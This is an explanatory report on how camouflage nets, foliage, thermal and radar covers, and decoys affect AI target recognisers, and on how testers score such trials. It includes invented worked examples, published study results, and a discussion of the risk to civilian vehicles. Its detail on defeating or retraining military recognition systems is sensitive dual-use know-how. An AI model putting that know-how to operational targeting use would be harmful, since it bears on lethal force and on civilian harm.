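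The broadest official rule on whether American testers must try to deceive an AI-enabled system is in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. Its 2023 version calls for tests realistic enough to give confidence that such weapons will work as expected against adaptive adversaries. Nets and decoys would count, but so would jamming, and a programme could satisfy the wording with very little of any of them. In the introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), its acting director, Carroll Quade, backs rigorous statistical design of experiments and better emulation of enemy threats. These general aims would cover a trial of camouflage but don't call for one. The resources chapter, with its shells and decoy items, is more specific, but it sets out what ranges should have and places no requirements on testers.

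More detailed instructions belong in the testing manuals that DOT&E had released by January 2025. *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, 2025) reported that the office expected the manuals to help, but that testers still lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for technologies such as AI. That was four months before the staff cuts. In the resources chapter a year later, DOT&E was still asking for people skilled in software integration and data analysis to measure how AI-enabled systems perform, and it planned a study of what expertise the recent cuts had removed.

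## How are the results scored, and what do the scores mean in use?

At the end of a trial, the testers have the ground truth and a list of the recogniser's declarations, each with a place, a time, a label and a score. Scoring starts with matching the declarations to the ground truth, and the rule for a match affects the result. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of a textbook on ATR, describes several common rules. A declaration may count as correct if it lies within a set distance of a real target, or if the region the recogniser marks overlaps the target by enough pixels. Suppose the permitted distance is 20 metres and a decoy stands 15 metres from a netted truck. If the recogniser misses the truck and reports the decoy, the scorer will credit it with finding the truck. Testers who use decoys therefore need a tight rule or plenty of space between objects.

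### Rates from a trial

The probability of detection is the share of real targets in the ground truth that the recogniser correctly detects. It means little alone, because a program that reported a target at every pixel would score 100 per cent. It can also exclude the vehicles most relevant here. According to the textbook, testers may excuse a recogniser for missing targets such as those out of range, mostly obscured or under camouflage netting. If a supplier quotes a detection rate of 90 per cent under that rule, the figure may not cover targets under nets at all.

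The probability of correct classification is the number of objects the recogniser labelled correctly divided by the number it classified. Testers usually calculate it from a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true class and a column for each reported class. Targets that the recogniser never detected are left out. If a net hides 22 of 40 trucks and the recogniser labels 17 of the other 18 correctly, the probability of correct classification is 94 per cent. A stricter detection stage can raise the figure, because only the easiest targets then reach the classifier.

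False declarations per area is the number of false reports divided by the area searched, usually in square kilometres. This works for a camera that looks straight down. When a camera looks towards the horizon, testers can't say how much ground it has covered, so they count false reports per frame, per hour or per square degree of view instead. With video, one rock can cause 30 false reports a second, so testers must decide whether to count that as one error or 30. Very low rates are also hard to verify. According to the textbook, verifying a rate of 0.001 per square kilometre would require ground truth for an area nearly the size of Connecticut.

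The decoy acceptance rate is the proportion of decoys that the recogniser reports as real targets. Evaluators should report it separately from other false declarations because the defender decides how many decoys to put out, whereas the number of rocks and tractors depends on the site. The Air Force's COMPASE Center uses the opposite figure for confusers, the confuser rejection rate.

Civilian vehicles are awkward to score. If an army truck is on the target list and the recogniser reports the civilian version of the same truck, the textbook lets each project decide whether that is a correct detection or a false alarm. Projects can settle this by putting such vehicles in a "don't care" class, which doesn't affect the score. This may be reasonable for comparing two algorithms, but it removes errors involving civilian vehicles from the results.

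None of these rates tells an operator how far to trust a box on the screen. For that, the operator needs the share of declarations that are real targets. Kerns (2007), in *Automatic Target Recognition User Interface Tool*, drew this distinction in a US Air Force thesis: the standard performance curves give the probability of a declaration when a target is present, while users need the probability that a target is present when they see a declaration. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) gives the conversion for people flagged by a surveillance system, and it applies equally to trucks:

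share real = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Here π is the proportion of objects that are real targets, s is the rate at which the system reports real targets, and q is the rate at which it reports other objects as targets. When real targets are rare, even a small q can produce more false reports than true ones. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses breast cancer screening as an example. If 1 per cent of women have cancer, and a test finds 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have cancer. People tend to overlook this effect, and there is no obvious reason why drone operators should be an exception.

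### R50, the measure used with people

Camouflage tests with human observers often produce a distance instead of a rate. This distance, called R50, is the range at which an observer has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the target. A shorter R50 means better camouflage. Testers can measure it outdoors by having observers walk towards the target one at a time, but the U.S. Army Test and Evaluation Command warns in its test procedure that this is slow and expensive. The alternative is photosimulation, in which observers look at photographs taken from a series of distances.

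One of the larger published examples is the U.S. Army Natick Soldier Research, Development and Engineering Center's *Photosimulation Camouflage Detection Test* (2009), which compared 18 uniform patterns using 913 observers. A photographer took pictures of a soldier standing with his back to the camera in nine desert, woodland and urban scenes, at distances from 25 to 400 metres. The observers, nearly all serving soldiers, sat 36 inches from a monitor so that the figure looked about as large as it would to the naked eye. Each observer saw one pattern in all nine scenes. The pictures in each series ran from farthest to nearest, and the observer had 14 seconds to click on the soldier before the next one appeared. The software counted a hit if the click fell inside a box one and a half times the height and width of the figure.

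In about a fifth of the results, the observer scored a hit at long range and then missed at closer distances. The observer might have made a lucky guess, or a slow computer might have lost a click. The Natick analysts tried three rules for setting the detection distance in these cases. In one sample record, working outwards from the nearest picture and stopping before the first miss gives 150 metres, while working inwards from 400 metres and stopping at the first hit gives 250. They chose an intermediate rule that required three hits within four neighbouring distances. They also corrected for the gaps in distance between pictures. An observer who first clicked at 50 metres might have seen the soldier at 70, so they spread such detections evenly between 50 metres and the next distance, 75. The R50 is the median of the resulting distances.

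The patterns' scores depended heavily on the background. Of the 13 patterns in the final analysis, a British desert pattern ranked first in the desert and last in woodland, and a single average across the two backgrounds would have hidden both results. In woodland, the R50 ranged from 36 metres for the best pattern to 400 metres, the limit of the test, for the worst.

R50 does not account for false alarms, which matter when testing decoys. Every picture in the Natick test contained a soldier in full view, so the test could not show how often people would report a soldier in an empty scene. Testers could calculate a similar range for a recogniser, at which it reports the target in half of its looks, but the result would depend on the declaration threshold. They would also need many different looks, because 900 runs of the same software on one photograph will normally give the same output,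 whereas 900 people may disagree about it. *Evaluation techniques for modern military camouflage*, a review from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, argues that the methods and metrics for testing camouflage must be re-evaluated because of AI-powered detection.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Testers fly a drone past army trucks and record what the recogniser reports, with no person checking the output. The recogniser identifies bare trucks in 34 of 40 looks (85 per cent) and netted trucks in 18 of 40 (45 per cent). It also mistakes decoys for trucks in 26 of 40 looks (65 per cent).

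With only 40 looks, chance can shift the measured rate a lot. Higdon gives the usual formula for a 95 per cent interval, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n the number of looks. For the netted trucks it gives about 30 to 60 per cent, and a variant that works better with small samples gives 31 to 60. The interval for the drop from 85 to 45 per cent is roughly 21 to 59 percentage points. The net almost certainly helped in these conditions, but the testers can't say whether it prevented a quarter of the recognitions or well over half. A matched comparison would probably narrow the range. If the 40 looks were 40 frames from four passes, the true range would be wider.

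Suppose a brigade hides 100 trucks under these nets and puts out one decoy for each. On average the recogniser reports 45 trucks and 65 decoys, so 41 per cent of its declarations are real trucks. With three decoys per truck, it reports 45 trucks and 195 decoys, and the share falls to 19 per cent. The nets, the quality of the decoys and the recogniser's own rates are the same in both cases.

Most places where armies fight also have civilian traffic. Suppose there is again one decoy per military truck, but also 20 civilian trucks for every military one, and that the recogniser falsely reports 2 per cent of the civilian trucks as targets. That adds 40 false declarations, and the share of declarations that are real targets falls from 41 to 30 per cent. To find more of the 55 netted trucks it missed, the side using the recogniser lowers the declaration threshold. The declaration rates rise to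 60 per cent for netted trucks, 80 per cent for decoys and 8 per cent for civilian trucks.

| | Present | Reported at the original threshold | Reported at the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netted military trucks | 100 | 45 | 60 |
| Decoys | 100 | 65 | 80 |
| Civilian trucks | 2,000 | 40 | 160 |
| All declarations | | 150 | 300 |
| Share that are real targets | | 30% | 20% |

An overall accuracy figure would hide nearly all of this. At the original threshold the recogniser is right about 45 netted trucks, 35 decoys and 1,960 civilian trucks, which is 2,040 out of 2,200, or 93 per cent. Without the brigade's nets and decoys, accuracy would have been 97 per cent. The deception has cut the detection rate almost in half and produced more false targets than true ones, yet accuracy has fallen by only four points, because most of the objects are civilian trucks and most of those are easy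 to classify. A recogniser that never reported anything would score 95 per cent, because it would be right about every decoy and every civilian truck. An accuracy percentage for a fielded system, such as the American Maven, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what mix of objects it came from.

Engineers often show the trade-off between misses and false declarations as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the probability of detection against the probability of a false alarm as the threshold changes. They may summarise the curve by the area under it. According to the textbook, two curves with completely different shapes can have the same area, so one recogniser might be much better at the strict thresholds an army would use. The area also does not reflect how rare targets are. In its calculations for defences against deepfakes, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just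 Deepfakes* (2026) found that the share of alarms that were correct varied more than tenfold with the frequency of attacks, while the area under the curve stayed the same. It recommends that evaluators state the frequency they assume and give results for a plausible range. For a camouflage trial, that would mean reporting the share of declarations that are real targets for several mixes of military vehicles, decoys and civilian traffic.

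### The risk to civilian vehicles

In the worked example, which uses invented numbers, the lower threshold finds 15 more military trucks but also declares 120 more civilian ones, or eight for each extra military truck. Civilian trucks rise from 27 to 53 per cent of all declarations. The effect is general because a net lowers the scores of real targets towards those of ordinary vehicles, so a threshold low enough to catch the netted targets will also catch more ordinary vehicles.

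Retraining could have a similar effect without any change in the threshold. If developers train a recogniser to score a lumpy shape under fabric as a possible army truck, it may also give a higher score to a farm trailer under a tarpaulin. Whenever developers tune a system against camouflage, testers should measure the civilian rate again and include some covered civilian vehicles.

Trials also need many more looks at civilian vehicles than at military ones, because a trial that measures the effect of a net quite well may be almost useless for estimating the danger to civilians. If the recogniser makes no mistakes in 40 looks at civilian trucks, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. With 20 civilian trucks per military vehicle, the recogniser could therefore declare anywhere from zero to 1.4 civilian trucks as targets for every netted truck. At the original rates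 for trucks and decoys, the share of declarations that are real targets could be anything from 18 to 41 per cent.

A munition that searches and attacks by itself has no analyst to reject a civilian truck. If the software only cues an analyst, the analyst would have to reject three in every four civilian trucks to bring the 160 at the lower threshold back down to 40. How reliably people correct such software is uncertain. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) describes an experiment in which West Point cadets and members of the public identified aircraft with the help of advice, some of it from an AI. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice less than half as often as the public did. This suggests training or selection may help, though identifying aircraft from a guide is much easier than working in a strike cell.

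DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, described the false-alarm rate in radar images as "unacceptably high" for both people and machines when it explained the purpose of its TRACE programme, which is now complete. It said an adversary could use background traffic as well as decoys to degrade recognition. DARPA gave no figures in that explanation.

### Scoring by the effect on the mission

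All the measures so far concern what a machine or person reports. Commanders care more about how many munitions the enemy wastes, how much time it loses and how many real targets survive as a result. In its report for the 2012 financial year, DOT&E said the question in operational tests is whether a unit equipped with the system can accomplish its mission.

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, calculated how false declarations affect the chance of success for a munition that searches an area autonomously. The munition destroys itself in its first attack, so attacking a lookalike wastes it. The false target attack rate, α, is the number of lookalikes per square kilometre multiplied by the chance that the munition attacks each one it meets. If a single target is equally likely to be anywhere in an area A, and the lookalikes are scattered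 at random, the chance of reaching the target before wasting the munition is (1 − e^(−αA))/(αA). Jacques multiplies this by the chance of recognising the target and the chance of killing it. If both are 80 per cent and the area is 50 square kilometres, the chance of success is 62 per cent when α is 0.001 per square kilometre, 50 per cent when it is 0.01, and 13 per cent when it is 0.1.

The rates from the invented trial can go into the same formula, leaving out civilian traffic and again assuming that the munition kills 80 per cent of the targets it recognises. Without decoys, the munition destroys a bare truck 68 per cent of the time and a netted truck 36 per cent of the time. If the defenders leave the truck bare but scatter an average of five decoys over the 50 square kilometres, α is 0.065 and the chance of losing the truck falls to 20 per cent. The bare truck is then more likely to survive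 than a netted one without decoys, even though the decoys fail completely when judged by probability of detection, because the recogniser still reports the truck in 85 per cent of looks. With both the net and the decoys, the chance of losing the truck is about 11 per cent.

These figures apply to one munition searching for one truck. Jacques found that false targets matter far less when there are many real ones, because a munition that misses one target may still find another. Several munitions flying the same path in the same direction are likely to mistake the same lookalike for a target, so they have a lower chance of success than the same number flying opposing paths. Jacques also points out that α depends on the terrain as well as the recogniser. It would be much lower for a Scud missile launcher in the desert than for a command van near a motorway junction. An analyst can enter civilian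 vehicles as a separate class and estimate how many the munition would attack, which a plain count of wasted munitions would not show.

The threshold can change during a flight. Rosario (2007), in *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, calculated how a search munition should vary it to maximise the chance of attacking the real target. One plausible policy is to accept weaker candidates towards the end of the search, when a mistaken attack gives up little remaining search time. However, a mistaken attack on a civilian vehicle does the same harm to anyone inside whenever it happens.

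People can waste ammunition on a decoy even when it hasn't deceived them. In the US Army's 1993 decoy test at Fort Hunter Liggett, tank crews aimed a large fraction of their engagements at decoys and other false targets, whether or not they could tell decoys from real vehicles. BRTRC's *Deception Algorithm* (1994), a contractor's analysis of the data, therefore calculates the chance of an engagement separately for decoys that a crew takes for real, recognises as decoys or can't identify. The measured probabilities are in a classified annex. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a crew takes 30 per cent of decoys for real and fires at 80 per cent of those. It recognises 50 per cent as decoys but fires at 30 per cent of those to be safe, and it fires at half of the 20 per cent that it can't identify. In total, it fires at 49 per cent of the decoys, although only 30 per cent deceived it.

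BRTRC reports that, in combat models, decoys improved the ratio of enemy to friendly losses by 20 to 50 per cent. This evidence concerns human crews and simulated battles, and does not show how a recogniser would have performed. BRTRC also lists effects that the Fort Hunter Liggett test could not measure, such as attackers changing their route or taking longer to choose a target. Lost time can matter even if no decoy draws fire. In the worked example, an analyst who needs one minute to check each declaration would spend more than an hour on the 65 decoys at the original threshold, even if the analyst rejected them all. Finabel (2025), a European body for cooperation between armies, adds that an enemy that spends ammunition and time on false targets may lose confidence in its own intelligence and begin to hesitate. This could also protect real vehicles, if enemy crews start to mistake them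 for decoys.

Decoys can also attract fire and still harm the side that uses them. Blanks (1994), in *An Effectiveness Analysis of the Tactical Employment of Decoys*, counted detections, shots and losses in two Army combat simulations, and concluded that decoys help when commanders build them into their plan of manoeuvre but may otherwise put the operation at risk. Blanks, who had commanded a tank company in Germany, also describes a night exercise at Hohenfels in which the company placed seven dummy tanks in front of a weakly defended approach. The attackers fired many rounds at the dummies and manoeuvred against them, which exposed their flanks to a platoon of real tanks, and they lost nearly all of their leading armoured team. The platoon was itself reduced to a single tank with no working thermal sight. The attacking commander then turned the whole force towards ground the defenders had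 prepared as a trap, where it lost almost all its remaining vehicles. Measured by rounds wasted and delay, the dummies did very well, even though the platoon beside them barely survived. Nobody can tell how much of the final result was due to the dummies and how much to the attacking commander's decision to change direction.

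## How much do nets, foliage and thermal covers reduce recognition?

The clearest public figures come from a Dutch test of September 2026. A recogniser trained on bare military vehicles scored 86.6 out of 100 on photographs of bare vehicles and 56.8 on photographs of camouflaged ones. Most of the camouflaged photographs were close-ups taken from the ground. No public study appears to compare recognition rates for vehicles with and without nets in images from drones, thermal cameras or imaging radar. Researchers have published partial results, such as how much a net weakens a radar echo.

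### How each cover works and what gives it away

Foliage and nets mainly disguise a target's shape. A recogniser that works from ordinary photographs relies on edges and on parts that distinguish one vehicle from another, such as the barrel, turret and road wheels. A net over a howitzer replaces its straight edges with ragged ones and hides some of those parts. The net also has to block the howitzer's own colour and shine. Mikkelsen and Selj, in *Spectral reflectance and transmission properties of a multi-layered camouflage net*, found that two or three layers, depending on the wavelength, are enough to block reflections from whatever lies behind. Saab, the Swedish maker of Barracuda nets, offers a flat net with a printed pattern and, for woodland, a net with a second layer cut into a leaf-like fringe, according to its *The ultimate tactical advantage*.

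Wheel marks leading up to a vehicle can give it away even if the net works perfectly. A high net casts its own shadow, and a net pulled tight over a turret shows the turret's outline. Van der Burg, Toet and colleagues point out in *A Convolutional Neural Network as a Potential Tool for Camouflage Assessment* (2025) that movement reveals even a target that matches the background colour well, both to people and to vision software.

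A thermal cover with a low-emissivity surface can lower a vehicle's apparent temperature because it gives off less heat radiation at a given temperature, but it also reflects more radiation from its surroundings, chiefly the sky. Suppose a cover with an emissivity of 0.6 lies on grass with an emissivity of 0.95, and both are at 20 °C. Under a clear sky that radiates like a surface at −20 °C, the cover appears to a thermal camera to be at about 6 °C and the grass at 18 °C. Under cloud at 10 °C, they appear to be at 16 °C and 19 °C. A cover that nearly matches the grass under cloud can therefore show up as a cold patch when the sky clears.

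Insulation keeps the engine's heat from reaching the outer surface, but mostly only for a time. If the engine keeps running, the cover slowly warms, and exhaust and hot air escape at the edges. Wang and colleagues list engines, exhausts, tracks and sun-heated metal among the heat patterns that can reveal a camouflaged vehicle.

A net can also stand out on a thermal camera, because thin fabric stores little heat and therefore warms and cools faster than soil or trees. A paper on an outdoor experiment, published by the optics society SPIE, cites earlier findings that a net blends into its background as long as their temperatures stay within about 4 °C of each other. In the experiment, the net's rapid temperature changes exposed it. Patches of different emissivity didn't solve the problem, but a sponge material mixed with resin helped. A 4 °C difference is 200 times what even a handheld thermal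 scope can detect, so the net presumably blends in only because the temperature of natural ground also varies by several degrees.

Radar passes through nets designed only for visible light, as Popular Science explains in *Saab says it has solved a modern camouflage conundrum*. Multispectral nets that also work against radar contain conductive material, which absorbs or scatters part of each pulse. The pulse crosses the net twice, so a net that lets through a quarter of the energy each way cuts the vehicle's echo to a sixteenth. The vehicle still stops the pulse from reaching the ground behind it, which leaves a dark shadow in the image. A net that reflects too strongly will appear as a bright patch.

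### A recogniser tested on covered vehicles

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues measured how much covers reduce a recogniser's performance and how much of that loss retraining can recover. Most of the team work at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation. They trained a detector, MM GroundingDINO, on 360 photographs of bare vehicles, 24 for each of 15 military types. They could find camouflaged pictures of only seven types: the CV90, PzH 2000, M1A2, T-90, Leopard 2, M109 and Fennek. For these they had 190 bare test images and 303 camouflaged ones, 93 with foliage, 141 with netting and 69 with multispectral covers.

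With no camouflage in its training data, the detector's average precision fell from 86.6 on bare vehicles to 75.4 under multispectral covers, 60.4 under netting and 54.1 under foliage. This metric counts a detection as correct only if it has the right label and a well-placed box. Stein and colleagues think the multispectral covers lowered the score less because they changed the vehicle's surface texture but left its outline largely intact, whereas branches and nets broke it up.

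That difference may also have arisen because the multispectral pictures showed only four of the seven types, leaving out the M109, the PzH 2000 and the T-90, so the detector had fewer similar vehicles to confuse. The bare score of 86.6 covers all seven types, so the 11-point drop isn't a like-for-like comparison. The team also collected the camouflaged pictures from the web instead of photographing the same vehicle bare and covered, as a matched field trial would. The angle, distance and background may therefore differ between the groups as well as the cover.

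Software alone made the errors behind this drop, and most were probably wrong classifications, so the drop doesn't mean that the detector failed to find a third of the vehicles. The vehicle is usually in plain view in these pictures, and Stein and colleagues say the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. Six of the seven types have broadly similar barrels, turrets, hulls and tracks. If the detector labels a netted M109 as a PzH 2000, it loses points, but an operator looking for any self-propelled howitzer would still have found one.

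The team then tested whether adding artificial camouflage to the training pictures would help. They used two image-editing models, Qwen Image Edit 2509 and Flux.2 Dev, to add branches, nets or multispectral covers to training photographs of uncovered vehicles, and trained the detector again on a mixture of originals and edited copies. As a control, they made another set by drawing black bars across the vehicles. The bars hide parts of a vehicle without looking like camouflage, so they show how much of any improvement comes just from training on partly hidden objects.

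| Training images | Bare | All covers | Foliage | Netting | Multispectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| 25% with black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| 25% edited by Flux | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| 25% edited by Qwen | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| 25% edited by fine-tuned Qwen | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
| 50% edited by fine-tuned Qwen | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

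Qwen's edits recovered about 60 per cent of the loss under foliage and 55 per cent under netting, without lowering the score on bare vehicles. Across all covers, the black bars alone gave 5.8 of the 13.1 points gained. For foliage, however, the bars added only 4.5 points, compared with 20.1 for the realistic edits, so the detector must have learned something about how vehicles look under branches.

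For multispectral covers, the same training lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9. Qwen and Flux drew these covers badly, probably because their training data included very few of them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Qwen on 14 pairs of pictures, each made up of a real photograph of a covered vehicle and a copy from which Qwen had removed the cover. When the improved edits made up half of the training set, the score rose to 79.8, but the results for foliage and netting got somewhat worse. The gain of 4.4 points over training on bare vehicles is fairly small, since repeated runs of the same training typically differed by one to three points in these two conditions.

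Using too many edited images in training made the detector worse. When the team trained it only on images edited by Flux, it scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on bare ones, apparently because it had learned to rely on flaws in the edits. The team also compared the training mixtures on the same test images used for the final scores, so the best scores may slightly overstate the method's performance.

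Foliage and nets made it much harder for one detector to identify vehicles in close-up photographs, and modest retraining recovered more than half of the lost performance. The test didn't cover vehicles only 30 pixels across and seen from above, where a net might hide them altogether. The team also tested multispectral nets only in ordinary photographs, although armies buy them largely for their effect on thermal cameras and radar. Because every test picture contained a vehicle, the team couldn't tell whether the retrained detector would also mistake empty nets or farm machinery under tarpaulins for targets.

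### Human observers, and software in their place

*Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness Against Ground-Based Surveillance* (Vitoul, Ivan and colleagues) reports an outdoor experiment at the Czech University of Defence that used human observers and no automated recogniser. Six objects stood about 180 to 360 metres from an observation post: an uncovered 120 mm mortar with a soldier kneeling beside it, a similar mortar covered with grass, a vehicle under a net, ammunition crates and packaging, and two decoy mortars, one made from a black plastic tube and one from logs. Twenty-three students searched for them first with the naked eye and then with six other tools in any order, including a manually flown drone, for up to three minutes each.

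| Tool | Detection success | Observers' own reliability rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Naked eye | 92% | 5 |
| MOSKITO, daylight channel only | 88% | 5 |
| Spotting scope | 80% | 4 |
| Binoculars | 78% | 3 |
| Aiming circle | 75% | 3 |
| Thermal scope | 70% | 2 |
| Drone | 65% | 2 |

Vitoul and colleagues conclude that the thermal scope and the MOSKITO, a device that combines several sensors, were the most effective tools, but in their own figures the thermal scope came second to last. The MOSKITO did well, but the observers used only its optical channel, so its result is not evidence about thermal detection. The naked eye's high score is also hard to reconcile with the statement that natural camouflage was nearly 90 per cent effective against it.

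The experiment gives little basis for estimating the effect of any particular cover. The bare mortar stood 250 metres away at the edge of a wood, while the grass-covered one was 310 metres away in open ground, so distance and background changed along with the cover. Vitoul and colleagues report that natural camouflage cut detection by up to 35 per cent with most tools. Some of that reduction could be due to the extra 60 metres, or to the soldier kneeling beside the uncovered mortar.

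More oddly, Vitoul and colleagues count the decoy positions' average "concealment effectiveness" of 70 per cent, based on the observers' ratings, as a success, even though a decoy fails if nobody notices it. The session also took place on one clear day in February, when there was little vegetation to hide behind. They call it a pilot study and recommend repeating it in summer with professional soldiers. The design could be useful for that if each object appeared both bare and covered in the same place.

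To save money on camouflage tests, Van der Burg and colleagues, most of whom work at TNO, asked whether a detector could replace human observers. They compared YOLOv4-tiny, a small, fast network trained on everyday pictures, with six people. Two of the six were authors of the study, and none had a military background. The targets were people in camouflage clothing, not vehicles.

For the main comparison, Van der Burg and colleagues pasted a man into photographs of scrubland and a city, in suits with different colours and patterns. Observers looked at 64 of these pictures, four times each. They pressed a key when they found the man, which gave a search time. They then moved their gaze towards him from the side until they could just recognise a person, which measured how much he stood out. The team compared both measures with the detector's confidence score, using a correlation that runs from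 −1 to 1 and shows how well two rankings agree. Higher confidence went with shorter search times (−0.65) and a more conspicuous target (0.76).

They repeated the comparison with 14 frames from a film of a soldier in a real forest. The correlation with conspicuousness was 0.58, and the correlation with search time fell to −0.30, which could easily be due to chance. The observers found the soldier in under a second in every frame, so there was little variation in search time for the detector to predict. The strong results therefore come from artificial pictures, though this test doesn't show that the detector fails in real forests.

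The detector's results differed most from people's for a fractal pattern in scrubland colours. At close range, the pattern's dark patches seemed to cut off the man's arms and other parts of his body. The detector gave him low scores, although people had no trouble spotting him. In the city scene, its confidence rose as he got further away and the patches blurred together. It also missed the soldier in the film when he squatted. A camouflage designer who relied on this detector alone would have overrated the fractal suit.

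A detector can therefore replace human judges for ranking similar covers in still pictures, if the designers have checked its results against people's on a sample of the same targets and distances. It is especially useful for comparing hundreds of possible hiding places in one scene, which are too many for a panel of observers to judge. It is a poor substitute at close range, with bold patterns or unusual poses, or whenever movement matters. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of detectors and human judges for vehicles under nets.

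Tests with a panel of soldiers can't certify a net against automated recognition, because the software may miss a target that people spot easily, or detect a regularity that they overlook. Tests with one detector can't certify a net against all others, since a pattern that defeats one network may not defeat another. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest concentrating on the networks an enemy is most likely to use, which are often the small, free ones.

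### Results from the air and in thermal infrared

Real nets appear in a set of drone images from the campus of the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich. Strauss, Bulatov and colleagues (2026), in *Multispectral Anomaly Detection*, used 272 of these scenes, taken from directly overhead at 10 centimetres per pixel. The researchers, from the Fraunhofer institute IOSB and the defence company Rheinmetall, trained a small YOLO network to mark camouflage nets, tarpaulins and people in uniform as a single class, "anomaly".

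The trained YOLO network found 94.5 per cent of the objects in colour images and 95.3 per cent in thermal images, with very few false reports. It scored over 0.96 on both kinds of image on a measure that combines misses and false reports and runs from 0 to 1. Two methods that look for pixels that stand out statistically from the rest of the scene, without learning from labelled examples, scored no higher than 0.13. The comparison is inexact because the researchers scored these methods pixel by pixel and the network by the boxes it drew. But it suggests that the nets blended well with their surroundings and that a recogniser could still find them once it had seen enough examples.

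The nets had no vehicles under them, so the test measured only how well the network found nets. It was also trained and tested on the same kinds of net at the same two sites. Strauss and colleagues say they used 90 per cent of the images for training and 10 per cent each for validation and testing, which adds up to 110 per cent, so either one of the figures is wrong or some images were used twice. A tenth of the images would be only about 27 for the final test. The result still matters to an army that issues the same net to every unit, because an enemy can collect pictures of that net and train on them.

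Wang and colleagues collected drone images of camouflaged vehicle targets. Their thermal recogniser found 52 per cent of the targets, and combining it with near-infrared and polarisation sensors raised this to 70 per cent. These figures don't measure how much the camouflage reduced recognition, because the collection has no bare vehicles for comparison. The camera specifications suggest that the targets were only about 9 to 13 pixels across in the thermal images, and a recogniser might well miss many bare vehicles at that size.

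A useful estimate of how much thermal covers reduce recognition would need measurements over days or weeks, at all hours and in different weather. Such measurements exist for materials. In *Experimental evaluation of thermal camouflage effectiveness*, Jacobs (1995) analysed five consecutive weeks of data in summer and winter from a campaign at the Dutch air base of Gilze-Rijen. Such data can show how often a cover stays thermally close to its background. However, no public study seems to have run a modern recogniser on weeks of thermal images of the same vehicle with and without its cover.

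Buyers can't always rely on the specifications for camouflage nets. *Laboratory Studies of Infrared Radiation Transmission of Camouflage Net Materials* warns that suppliers often don't define how well their nets mask heat. A separate analysis published by SPIE found that several recent tenders used a wrong formula for the share of heat radiation that passes through a net. The formula makes the result depend on the laboratory's temperature, which should cancel out, so an army could reject a good net or accept a bad one.

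### What radar nets do to the echo

The most precise public measurements of radar camouflage nets used metal reflectors instead of vehicles. Larsson and Jersblad (2011), in *Near-field SAR for signature and camouflage evaluation in realistic backgrounds*, mounted a radar on a 5.4-metre rail on the back of a truck. Sliding the radar along the rail had the same effect as flying it past the target, and gave images with 30-centimetre resolution at 100 metres. They recorded three corner-shaped reflectors of different strengths, first bare and then under each of two nets.

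Of the two nets, the one denser to radar weakened the echoes by 11.1 to 13.5 decibels, to between a thirteenth and a twenty-second of their original strength. The more open net weakened them by only 2.1 to 3.4 decibels, to roughly half. Both nets could count as radar camouflage, so a buyer learns very little from that description alone.

Recognition depends on how far the remaining echo stands out from the ground, which can be estimated roughly from Larsson and Jersblad's figures. An equal-sized patch of bare ground returned about −10 decibels on their scale. The strongest reflector returned 19.9 decibels without a net, about 1,000 times as much as the ground, and 8.4 decibels under the denser net, about 70 times as much. The weakest reflector's echo fell from 25 times the ground's to about twice. A tank has strong and weak reflecting points, so a net like this might remove many of the details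 that identify it and still leave enough bright points for a recogniser to detect that something is there. This is an inference from the reflector measurements, because Larsson and Jersblad made radar images of a T-72 tank from three angles but published only images without a net, and they ran no recogniser.

They also explain why comparisons from aircraft are so scarce. They consider both ways of making them complicated and inaccurate: using two identical vehicles, one bare and one covered, in precisely known positions, or flying exactly the same route twice. In a later paper, *Advances in SAR-ISAR blending*, Larsson and Jersblad (2017) add that a complete set of measurements is expensive because it requires many orientations and viewing angles for every target. They propose measuring the target on the ground and inserting the result into a radar image of real terrain.

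In *Camouflage effectiveness of static nets in SAR images*, Jersblad and Larsson assessed nets over STANDCAM, a standard test target that the German Army developed. They measured a net's effectiveness by the contrast between the target and the background, and noted that specialists had no commonly recognised method for judging static nets in radar images. Contrast is a sensible starting point, but it can't show whether a recogniser would label the object correctly.

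The usual radar benchmarks don't show how much camouflage reduces recognition. Zhou and colleagues list it among the conditions that make radar recognition harder, but give no figure for its effect. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) tested partly hidden vehicles from the standard MSTAR collection, but the obstructions were simulated. High scores on bare vehicles aren't much of a guide either. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports that networks now score about 99 per cent on MSTAR's standard test. On a newer collection, ATRNet-STAR, a network achieved 63.3 per cent even after the researchers removed the vehicle from the image. If a network like that kept most of its accuracy when a net covered the vehicle, it might be recognising the background.

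### Makers' claims and independent measurements

Much of the public information about radar nets comes from people with an interest in selling them. When they published the 2011 measurements, Larsson worked for both Saab and Lund University, and Jersblad worked for Saab's Barracuda business. These ties don't make the figures wrong, and the two gave error margins, described their equipment and published the poor results of the more open net alongside the good ones. But independent researchers should repeat the work.

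*A Multispectral Camouflage Net Evaluation Capability* describes laboratory tests at Belgium's Royal Military Academy. The tests covered three multispectral nets in visible light, in near and thermal infrared, and at radar frequencies of 9 to 11 gigahertz. An independent laboratory can use such tests to check whether a net meets its specification.

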